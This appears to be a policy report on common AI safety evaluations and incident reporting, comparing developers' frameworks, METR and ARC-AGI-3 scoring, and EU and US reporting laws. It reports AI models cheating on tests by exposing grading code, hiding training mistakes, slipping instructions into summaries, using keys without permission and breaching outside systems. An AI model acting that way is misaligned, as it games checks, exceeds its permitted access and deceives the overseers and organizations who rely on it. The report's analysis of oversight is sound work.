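# Government mandates for common AI safety evaluations and incident reports

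## What would a common evaluation or incident-reporting protocol fix?

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities, such as skill at cyber-attacks, and some tell the public or the authorities when a model causes harm. A protocol is an agreed procedure that sets what a company tests or reports, how, when, in what form and to whom. The industry has few protocols in common. Consistent practices for testing AI models are only beginning to emerge, according to *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, on which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took comments until March 2026.

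A government can try to make a protocol common through a mandate, a legal duty enforced by a penalty or the loss of market access. Whether that would help depends on which part of evaluation or incident reporting the mandate standardizes, and how strictly.

### Developers, evaluations and incidents

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. One example is OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which launched the GPT-5.6 family of models in the summer of 2026, with a model called Sol at the top.

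An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, run to judge whether it is safe to train further, use or release. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, ran one on Sol in June 2026. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave Sol more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, and estimated the length of task that Sol completes half the time. Sol worked inside a harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions during a test and so affects its score.

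Developers are usually the first to read such results, because they have to decide what precautions a model needs. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in the family as "High" in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk under the company's own rules, and describes the safeguards OpenAI added as a result. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by Canada's AI Safety Institute, notes that regulators and businesses that buy AI systems also use test results to assess risks and compare products. Outside readers do not always get an unfiltered account. For example, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's (2026) report on Sol before publication.

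An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or crossed a limit set for it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists the case of an AI system that accidentally deleted all of a company's code. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), an OECD paper, sets out a form for reporting such events. The victim or the developer would describe the deletion, mark the AI system as its "direct cause", rate the severity, choose "economic/property" as the type of harm and attach evidence. An authority could then decide whether to investigate, and other developers could check their own products for the same fault. If an engineer had stopped the deletion in time, it would have been a near miss, an event that caused no harm but could foreseeably have become an incident.

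### Five layers

A protocol can standardise five layers of these practices, and agreement on one layer leaves the others open.

| Layer | For an evaluation | For an incident report |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | What counts as a dangerous capability | What counts as an incident or a near miss |
| Trigger | When a developer must test | When a developer must report, and how fast |
| Method | Tasks, settings and scoring rules | How investigators establish what happened and why |
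| Format | Fields in the published results | Fields in the form |
| Threshold | The result that demands safeguards or a halt | The severity that demands an official response |

The first disagreement is over what counts as an incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions in use. The AI Incident Database, a public register, accepts "near harm" events. The OECD calls an event an incident only if it led to harm, and a "hazard" if it could plausibly have done so. Wei and Heim count near misses as incidents. The deletion that an engineer stopped in time would therefore count as an incident in some registers but not in others.

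Legal definitions often determine which events must be reported. California's frontier AI law, for instance, covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, even if nobody is harmed.

Evaluation method has the largest effect on test scores, and Sol is an extreme example. The model broke the rules of the tasks more often than any public model METR had tested on the same harness. METR normally counts rule-breaking attempts as failures, which gave Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting the same attempts as successes gave over 270 hours, according to Transformer.

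Most settings have smaller effects, but there are many of them. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of government AI institutes in nine countries and the European Union, lists settings such as how long the model may reason, how many attempts it gets, which company's servers run it and whether its safeguards are on. The network advises evaluators to score answers the same way every time, but lets them vary how they obtain those answers. A prompt that suits one model may suit another badly, so a tester who wants to know the most a model can do has to adapt the prompt to it. A rule requiring "the same method" could therefore mean identical instructions or an equal effort to bring out each model's best, and the two can rank models differently.

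Format is the easiest part of a protocol to agree on, and much current drafting deals with it. The OECD form has 29 fields, of which seven are compulsory. The date, country, developer and name of the AI system are optional, so a report can meet the form's requirements without identifying the model, unless a national authority makes more fields compulsory. NIST presents a planned international standard, ISO/IEC 25870, as covering the data elements of incident reports, which is narrower than incident management as a whole. For evaluations, *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a template covering prompts, scoring, access conditions and uncertainty.

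Thresholds determine which results require action, but international thresholds for incidents are largely missing. In *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) found no operational criteria for deciding when an incident calls for coordination between countries. A government could therefore receive a complete report and still have no rule for whether to contact other governments.

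### Two firms, one form

Suppose two invented developers, Alder and Birch, report their cyber-attack tests on the same government form, which asks for the model's name, the number of tasks and the percentage solved. Both use the same 100 tasks, and both models have a 20% chance of solving any given task on a single attempt. Alder allows one attempt per task and reports 20%. Birch allows ten and counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds, a rule called pass@k. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For *p* = 0.2 and *k* = 10 that is about 0.89, so Birch reports 89%. If the government restricts every model that scores above 50%, it will restrict Birch's model but not Alder's, although the two are equally capable, and so penalize Birch for testing more thoroughly.

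Adding a field for the number of attempts would show the mismatch but not fix it. A model with a one-in-five chance of solving each task on any attempt scores about 20% with one attempt per task and about 89% with ten. A model that always solves the same 20 tasks and never the other 80 scores 20% both times. Alder's figure could come from either model, so nobody can convert it to Birch's scale without the results of each attempt.

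Suppose a fault in the coding agents of two firms, Alder and Birch, wipes the files of 40 customers at each firm. Both firms restore the files within a day and correct the fault three weeks later. Alder files one report and lists the day it restored the files as the end date. Birch files 40 reports and lists the day it corrected the fault. The official statistics then show one day-long incident for Alder and 40 three-week incidents for Birch, although both firms filled in every field honestly. Sidhu and colleagues found these gaps in real frameworks. The European Commission's template has an "end date" field but doesn't formally define it, and whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or many remains an open question.

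### Sharing, reporting and response

Some information about failures is never submitted on a form. In *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three activities that policy debates often confuse. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

- **Information sharing** is a continuous exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers and governments. No particular event sets it off, and it depends on trust.
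- **Incident reporting** is a formal notice, usually from a company to an authority, after an event that meets defined criteria. Usually a law or an order requires it.
- **Incident response** is the work of containing an incident, repairing the damage and recovering from it, often under time pressure.

Alder's engineers are responding when they cut off the agent's access and restore the files. Alder is reporting when it notifies the regulator, and sharing when it warns Birch about the fault.

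Rules that suit one of these activities can damage another. The Forum argues that companies will tell each other less if telling a competitor something can trigger a duty to report it to the state, and it would leave near misses mostly to voluntary channels. Its members would bear the reporting duty, so they have an interest in keeping it narrow. Other writers whom Sidhu and colleagues cite want compulsory reports of every incident and near miss. However, Wei and Heim's review of nine safety-critical industries supports the Forum's worry about candour. They found that few reporting systems serve both learning and accountability, since people who fear a fine are less likely to volunteer what went wrong. They suggest that a government that wants both may need separate systems.

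Members of the Frontier Model Forum have shared information under a voluntary agreement since March 2025. The Forum credits the agreement with concrete safety improvements but names none of them. It takes no part in mandatory incident reporting, so its channel does not replace a public one. A duty to report would not by itself give the authority the staff and procedures it needs to act on the reports.

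### Four strengths of government action

Governments can push for common practice with four degrees of force, and Alder and Birch show what each would change.

**Guidance**, such as NIST's draft and the NAAIMES document, is advice with no penalty for ignoring it. NAAIMES advises evaluators to record how they set up a test and how they combined repeated attempts into a score, and Alder could follow or ignore that advice.

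**Requiring developers to publish their methods** still lets them choose their own tests. Alder would keep using one attempt and Birch ten, but both would have to disclose the number. Readers would learn that the two scores are not comparable, and each firm would have to defend its choice in public.

**A duty to meet a named standard** legally binds developers to the requirements in a document but lets them decide how to meet them. Its effect depends on how specific the document is. A standard that requires only valid and reproducible tests would allow both firms' methods, because each is exactly reproducible even though they produce different scores. One that requires at least ten attempts would bring Alder's score much closer to Birch's.

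A prescribed evaluation method fixes the tasks, settings and scoring rule, so two firms' scores can be compared directly if both run the test as written.

Anything stronger than guidance is a mandate. A government can choose a different strength for each layer. For example, it might prescribe the incident form, require developers to publish their test methods, and offer only guidance on thresholds.

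### Gains and costs of comparability

A common protocol would make incident reports comparable, so officials could add them up. One account of a deleted database is little help in estimating how often coding agents delete databases, and hundreds of accounts help only if the people who wrote them counted in the same way. Sidhu and colleagues say this kind of analysis requires a common taxonomy and a common reporting system. Comparable reports also let a developer or regulator learn from a failure elsewhere before a similar one happens in their own company or jurisdiction, which is the main benefit Perset and colleagues expect from the OECD form.

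A common evaluation protocol would allow a threshold that treats equal models equally, so that no firm could lower its score by testing less. To do this, the protocol would have to set rules for handling uncertainty as well as a common test method. ISED gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a rival that scores 87 may be no better, and a threshold of 85 would separate the two partly by luck.

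Uniformity also has drawbacks. Different testers find different weaknesses, so requiring a single test narrows the search for them. Developers can train towards a test whose content they know. If the questions become public, they may enter the training data of later models, and the score would no longer predict how a model handles new problems. ISED therefore recommends keeping a large share of the questions secret, and warns that rigid standards may encourage gaming or limit innovation.

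A common practice is also hard to leave. Each firm loses something by giving up the practice it already uses, and every revision breaks the comparison with earlier years. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a system for classifying incidents by technology would now put most incidents under "other" if someone had designed it before the present type of language model existed. Test methods may age as quickly. The NAAIMES guidance leaves out tests of agents, which are models that use tools and carry out long tasks by themselves, although METR's test of Sol was one. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by the UK AI Security Institute, names agents as a focus of the network's next round of work.

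These costs are a reason to wait before settling on an evaluation method. But for incident forms, Perset and colleagues argue that countries should align before they build their own reporting schemes, because aligning afterwards would be costly and inefficient.

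## How much do developers' practices differ today?

Developers' real test results can differ as widely as those of the invented firms Alder and Birch. But their written safety policies differ less than their scores do, and a mandate that only prescribed the structure of those policies would mostly repeat what companies already do. Companies differ more in scoring, in the thresholds that trigger safeguards and in how soon they disclose incidents.

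### One model, three time horizons

METR calculated three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol from the same test data, including one of 11.3 hours and one of over 270 hours. They differ only in how METR treated attempts in which the model cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. On one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would grade it. On another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

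| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

Sol's time horizon depends largely on the long tasks, where its success rate falls towards half. Once METR discarded the attempts in which Sol cheated, it had no data left on several of the most informative long tasks. Sol's success rate drops early if those attempts count as failures, but hardly drops within METR's range of tasks if they count as successes. Discarding them leaves little evidence of where the rate drops, and raises the upper bound on the time horizon to more than five years of full-time work.

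Readers given only the figure of 11.3 or 270 hours cannot tell whether cheating was counted as failure or success. Counting it as failure treats Sol as unable to do a task that it might have managed honestly, while counting it as success gives Sol credit for breaking the test. The choice also affects rankings. Transformer reports that, under the usual rule, Sol is roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The 270-hour figure would put Sol far ahead of Opus 4.6, although a fair comparison would have to rescore the other models' cheating too.

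METR considers none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol fell short of OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. That conclusion therefore didn't depend on the scoring rule, though it depended partly on the developer's own numbers.

METR produced all three estimates, so the case is weak evidence that developers use conflicting rules. But it does show that two honest testers could reach very different estimates. METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of instructions also affect how often a model cheats, so estimates might still differ under a common scoring rule.

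### One benchmark, two harnesses

The second case led to a misleading public comparison. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. ARC Prize, which runs it, tested OpenAI's next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best score was 62.7% on one harness and 99.9% on another.

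The harnesses differ in what the model can remember. ARC Prize's Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next, in a form that ARC Prize cannot read, and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. A model on the Standard harness that doesn't write down a rule may have to discover it again. On games solved with both harnesses, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens, the small units of text that a model processes.

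| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores also come from different effort settings. At equal effort, the gap between harnesses ranges from 36 points at the maximum setting to about 80 at the low one. Effort hardly affects scores with the Provider Adapter but affects them a great deal on the Standard harness, where more effort doesn't always raise the score. Astra did better there with no reasoning than with a little.

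OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score" without naming the harness. News outlets then compared that score with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out the mismatch and acknowledges that the outlet had published the same comparison. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, still far above Sol, but about 37 points of the apparent improvement came from the change of harness.

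The effect of these settings was public before Astra's launch. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that Sol solved all six levels of one game when the company let it retain its reasoning and condense its conversations. No leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level of that game.

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, and the Provider Adapter harness to find out how well a model does with the features its maker built for it. There is a good case for using the second approach in safety tests, because a malicious user might have those features too. The drawback is that a comparison between two companies then measures their software as well as their models. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test dangerous abilities, but the same choice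 arises whenever a model works through many steps, as in a simulated cyber-attack.

### Similar frameworks, different thresholds

Most leading developers publish a safety framework, a document that explains how the company tests for severe risks and how it will respond to the results. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve of them. All twelve describe safeguards for released models, some form of accountability and a process for updating the framework. Nine set capability thresholds, nine state when or how often the company will test, and seven commit to drawing out a model's full abilities during tests.

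The table below compares five developers. The entries for OpenAI and Anthropic come from OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version). The other three come from METR's December 2025 comparison. CBRN refers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and a misaligned model is one that pursues goals its developer did not intend.

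| Developer | Risks covered | Thresholds | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Cyber-attacks, CBRN, harmful manipulation, loss of control | Three tiers for each risk except manipulation | Before release, with further assessment possible during development and afterwards |
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | Written descriptions of capability | A risk report every three to six months, plus an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model |
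| Google DeepMind | CBRN, cyber-attacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, misalignment | "Critical Capability Levels" | For a new model's first release, then after a material gain in ability |
| Microsoft | CBRN, cyber-attacks, advanced autonomy | Four levels, from low to critical | During and after initial training, before release, and at least every six months |
| xAI | Malicious use, loss of control | Scores on named tests | No timetable, by METR's count |

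All five cover biological weapons in some form, but they don't all use the same baseline. OpenAI asks whether a model gives a novice meaningful help beyond the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's baseline is a world without generative AI. For novel weapons, Anthropic's example of a baseline is having access to the best AI models of 2023. A later baseline already includes some help from AI, so the same model adds less to it.

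xAI's threshold measures something else altogether. The company accepts a model for release if it answers fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. That is mainly a test of whether the model refuses. OpenAI, by contrast, commits to testing a version that almost never refuses, to find out what the model knows. A knowledgeable model with reliable refusals could therefore meet xAI's limit and still cross OpenAI's threshold. Neither company would have made a mistake, but a regulator could not treat "below threshold" as the same finding in both cases.

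Developers' policies also differ on cyber-attacks. Anthropic's current policy has four thresholds, none specifically for cyber-attacks, although METR listed cyber operations among the risks in the version that applied in 2025. Anthropic may still be testing for cyber skills, since it notes that the policy doesn't cover every risk it considers important, but outsiders have no Anthropic cyber threshold to compare with OpenAI's three tiers.

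Risk lists differ even within OpenAI. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which it applied to Sol, tracks biological and chemical risk, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, adds manipulation and a broader category for loss of control. OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and believes that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

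Developers have different rules for when to test their models. The South Korean company Naver aims to test every quarter, and sooner if performance rises sixfold. Google DeepMind repeats its assessment when a new version has meaningful new abilities. Two companies could each follow their own rules and still publish results months apart, for models at different stages of training.

Developers' promises about outside testers are even looser. METR found that all twelve companies intended to have some kind of oversight, but such plans do not necessarily give outsiders any power. OpenAI treats third-party evaluations as one source of evidence when deciding whether a model has reached a threshold. Anthropic requires a full external review of a risk report only if the report covers a model that crosses its threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits important information. A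 trust that helps govern the company can also ask for one. METR warns readers not to rely on its evaluation of Sol as formal oversight, because OpenAI could have blocked some of its conclusions.

These frameworks can also change quickly, because the companies write them. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic originally promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. If it is clearly ahead with a highly capable model, it now promises to delay as needed to contain catastrophic risk, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. METR's count of eight companies with conditions for halting development includes Anthropic's older promise. OpenAI began rewriting its *Preparedness Framework* in August after it concluded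 that Astra might have reached the critical level for cyber-attacks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

### From an incident to its disclosure

Developers share even fewer practices for disclosing incidents. On 16 September 2026, OpenAI published its own disclosure framework together with six incident reports. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* quotes the company's statement that no industry-wide framework sets explicit standards for such disclosures. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, OpenAI also admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc". It had often waited until it could report several cases together, or had added them to the documents that accompany a new model.

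The table below lists some of the year's disclosures in order. The discovery dates for OpenAI's September reports come from Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. Those for the breach of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) covers the Anthropic case. "By" marks the latest possible date.

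| Incident | Happened | Developer knew | Became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model uploads a file so that it can cite it | October 2025 | 25 May 2026 | 16 September 2026 |
| Anthropic models breach three organizations during tests | From April 2026 | By 30 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI agents put a workbook on a public website | April 2026 | By 16 September | 16 September |
| OpenAI agents take over a dormant German wiki | Spring 2026 | By early September | Early September, through Reuters |
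| OpenAI model uses an exposed access key without permission | By 25 May 2026 | 25 May | 16 September |
| OpenAI models hide mistakes during GPT-5.6 training | By 9 July 2026 | 9 July | 16 September |
| OpenAI agents breach Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | 20 July | 16 July, through Hugging Face |
| Unreleased OpenAI model slips instructions into 27 summaries | By 9 August 2026 | 9 August | 16 September |
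| OpenAI model in training reaches the internet | 20 September 2026 | 20 September | By 25 September |

Long delays can come from slow discovery, slow publication or both. In the first row, the event and discovery dates come from different news reports that appear to describe the same case. If they do, OpenAI took about seven months to notice the upload and almost four more to report it publicly. For the access key, the hidden mistakes and the altered summaries, publication came 114, 69 and 38 days after discovery. A deadline that runs from discovery would shorten only the delay in publication, and it would start later for a company that monitors its models poorly.

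Most of the rows concern OpenAI, largely because it released a batch of dated reports, so readers can't use the table to rank companies by safety or openness. OpenAI warned that the six cases don't indicate how often its models misbehave. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI also disclosed similar incidents months after they happened. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), Anthropic reported its breaches only after OpenAI had disclosed its own.

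Publication dates also show little about when a developer warned the people affected. Hugging Face did not need a warning, because it had detected and contained the intruder itself before OpenAI traced the attack to its own models. OpenAI acknowledged an intrusion into RubyGems, a repository of software packages, after third parties reported it publicly, according to The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026).

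The German wiki case is different because OpenAI officials knew about it and chose not to disclose it. The company later said that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. A definition of reportable incidents that covered unauthorized activity short of a security breach might have led to disclosure, whereas faster detection would not have.

OpenAI has since set itself deadlines for publishing incidents. Any employee can flag a suspected case, and senior safety and alignment staff decide whether it needs investigation. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report* reports limits of six business days for a case that is ready to publish and 12 for one that needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, especially those that involve third parties, can take longer, and these could include the incidents in which outsiders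 most need prompt notice.

OpenAI handled the first prominent case after the announcement faster. On 20 September, a model in training exploited a network fault to reach the internet. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI had reported the incident by 25 September and that it halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. One quick disclosure under intense public scrutiny is weak evidence that OpenAI will keep meeting the deadlines, and no other developer has to follow them.

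### Convergence without a prescribed method

Developers' safety frameworks share an outline, in which a company names the risks, sets thresholds, tests against them and adds safeguards. This outline emerged without any government prescribing a test. METR proposed such frameworks in 2023, and a company piloted the first one that September. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish their own, and four more joined later.

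Legal requirements probably explain part of the agreement on risk categories, but it is hard to say how much of it is voluntary. GovAI describes the companies' frameworks as a foundation for the laws that followed in California, New York and the EU, and those laws have since influenced the frameworks. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that draws mainly on the EU's Code of Practice and also on California's law, lists four key risks: cyber-attacks, CBRN weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. OpenAI lists the same four in the framework it wrote for regulators, but three different categories in the one it wrote for itself.

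Testing tools have converged less, and sharing them solves only part of the problem. ARC Prize publishes its testing software and now labels every score with the harness used. Any developer can run the same public games, but a company can still advertise the score from whichever harness gives the higher result.

In a voluntary questionnaire under the G7's Hiroshima process, the OECD asks AI developers whether they use incident reports, including those from other organizations, to identify risks. In the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, one developer answered "yes". That answer is easy to compare with other companies' answers, but it doesn't show which incidents the developer examined or what it changed as a result.

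Common thresholds are still a proposal. OpenAI has called on leading developers to agree on safety standards and to demonstrate adequate safeguards before they pass each new level of capability, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. OpenAI suggests measuring those levels with a combination of perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, and other tests, and it has published figures for its own models as a starting point. Perplexity varies with the test text and with how the model splits that text into tokens, so developers would have to agree on both.

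## What do governments already require?

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on frontier AI. These laws set common deadlines for reporting serious incidents but mostly let developers choose their own tests and thresholds. A developer can be fined for breaking its own published rules, but it can comply easily by publishing weaker ones. The US federal government has relied mainly on voluntary agreements. In October 2026 it demanded that companies report incidents immediately but named no penalty for failing to do so.

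### Who the laws cover

The EU's AI Act covers the most models. Its safety rules apply to any company that used at least 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) to train a model available in the EU, unless the European AI Office grants a waiver. Article 55 requires these companies to evaluate their models, reduce severe risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

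The Code of Practice explains how to meet those duties. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a METR guide for laboratory staff, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the code's signatories. Signing is voluntary, and companies that don't sign have the same duties. Meta declined to sign, so it has to show by "alternative adequate means" that it complies, and it may face more requests for information and for access to its models. The European Commission's enforcement powers date from August 2026.

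California's SB 53 is also in force. Its threshold is 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure, and it places heavier duties on "large" developers, with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kodama and Chen describe it as very similar to the California law, but with faster incident reporting and more detailed safety frameworks. An office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee the act and can write rules to implement it, so some requirements may become more specific.

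Illinois passed SB 315 in July 2026. The law takes effect on the same day as New York's, but its duties to publish a framework and undergo audits begin a year later, on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that these laws apply to developers anywhere in the world if people in the three states can use their models.

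### Duties to report incidents

In the table below, the entries for California and the Code of Practice come from Kodama and Chen. The Illinois deadlines come from Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026), and the Illinois fines come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The last two rows are federal and list no penalty.

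| Rule, and who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice: signatories | Serious disruption to critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breach; death; other serious harm | 2 days; 5 days; 10 days; 15 days | European AI Office | Under the AI Act, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| AI Act, Article 73: providers of high-risk systems (not yet applicable) | Serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | National authority | Set by each member state |
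| California SB 53: frontier developers | Four kinds of critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers |
| California SB 53: frontier developers | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | A suitable authority, such as the police | As above |
| New York RAISE Act: large frontier developers | Safety incident | 72 hours | The new state office | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
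| Illinois SB 315: frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 72 hours; 24 if death or serious injury is imminent | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| Federal demand of 9 October 2026: all AI companies | "Incidents involving their models" | Immediately | Government, those affected and the public | None stated |
| Federal practices of 16 October 2026: organizations that train or test AI agents | Control incident or near miss | After any compulsory report | Two federal AI centres | None; voluntary |

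Article 73 mainly regulates products. It covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and would apply to a frontier developer that sold such a system itself. The EU's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. Until then, the Code's reporting deadlines are the main European ones for frontier developers.

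The triggers differ more than the deadlines do. California's 15-day rule covers four events:

- a death or injury caused by loss of control over a model
- a catastrophic risk that materializes
- unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, if it leads to death or injury
- a model that deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls.

The fourth does not require anyone to be harmed, but it excludes behaviour during tests designed to provoke deception. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of nine sets of rules, found that current US state bills set the threshold for a catastrophe at more than 50 to 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. The EU also counts disrupted infrastructure, violations of rights and environmental harm.

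Alder is an invented firm whose coding agent wiped the files of 40 customers. Under the EU's Code, Alder would have 15 days to report the incident if the loss amounted to serious harm to property. California would probably require no report, since nobody was hurt, the damage fell far short of a catastrophe and the agent deceived no one. The EU and California would then count different numbers of incidents for Alder, even if it complied fully with both.

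The required contents of a report also vary. In California, a report must give the nature and date of the incident and any link to the use of a frontier model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). It therefore doesn't have to explain why the incident happened. The European Code requires much more: a root-cause analysis, the chain of events, any patterns found in monitoring, and the corrective measures taken or recommended. The developer can decide how to investigate, but must send an interim report at least every four weeks until the problem is resolved and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

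Outsiders will see few of these reports in full because California exempts them from its public records law. The Attorney General or the Office of Emergency Services may share a report with the Governor, the legislature, state agencies or the federal government, but must first consider trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security, according to the text of the statute on CounselStack. Under the bill summary that Sidley reproduces, the Office must also open a reporting channel for the public as well as developers, so officials don't have to rely entirely on what a company notices or admits.

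Every frontier developer in California must report incidents within 15 days, but the clause on fines that Kodama and Chen quote covers only large developers. A smaller company could train a model above the computing threshold, miss the deadline and face no fine under that clause.

### The federal demand of October 2026

Before October, compliance with federal policy on frontier AI was voluntary. An executive order in June invited developers to give the government early access to their models. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that the administration's new AI framework had no process for companies to publicly report real-world incidents caused by unreleased models. Later that month, several AI companies signed a White House safety accord that President Trump called "morally binding".

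The government's tone changed on 9 October, after Anthropic told it that a model under test had submitted visa applications on the State Department's website. The leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that Trump had created five days earlier, declared that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm, and that "this notification and remediation process is not optional." *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) includes the full statement.

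The legal basis for the demand is unclear. In the statement, the officials cite a memorandum of understanding with leading AI companies and the government's responsibility to protect its systems and national security, but no statute that requires developers to report. They also don't name a penalty, define an incident or say what form a report should take. Curi and colleagues noted the same day that there was no enforcement mechanism.

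Later events suggest that the officials had announced a duty they had not yet created. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first formal meeting on 15 October, according to a White House account reported by Bloomberg and cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). It put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of building a reporting system. Two days later, its head, Jay Clayton, still described compulsory reporting as under consideration, MeriTalk reported. The 120 days end in mid-February 2027.

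The demand is not a mandate, because no stated penalty or loss of market access backs it. Companies may still obey, since a public refusal could lose them goodwill in Washington. But they cannot tell which events qualify or what rule they would break by reporting late.

Three federal agencies published a more precise document on 16 October. NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the federal agency for cybersecurity, issued voluntary practices for organizations that train or evaluate AI agents. The administration's term for advanced AI is "super intelligence", or SI, and the agencies define two kinds of event, as the National Law Review reports:

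- **An SI control incident** is significant "uninstructed" behaviour by an agent that undermines its operator's rules, controls or security, where these exist to limit the task or keep it under human oversight.
- **An SI control near miss** is an event that stopped short of an incident, although one was imminent or reasonably foreseeable.

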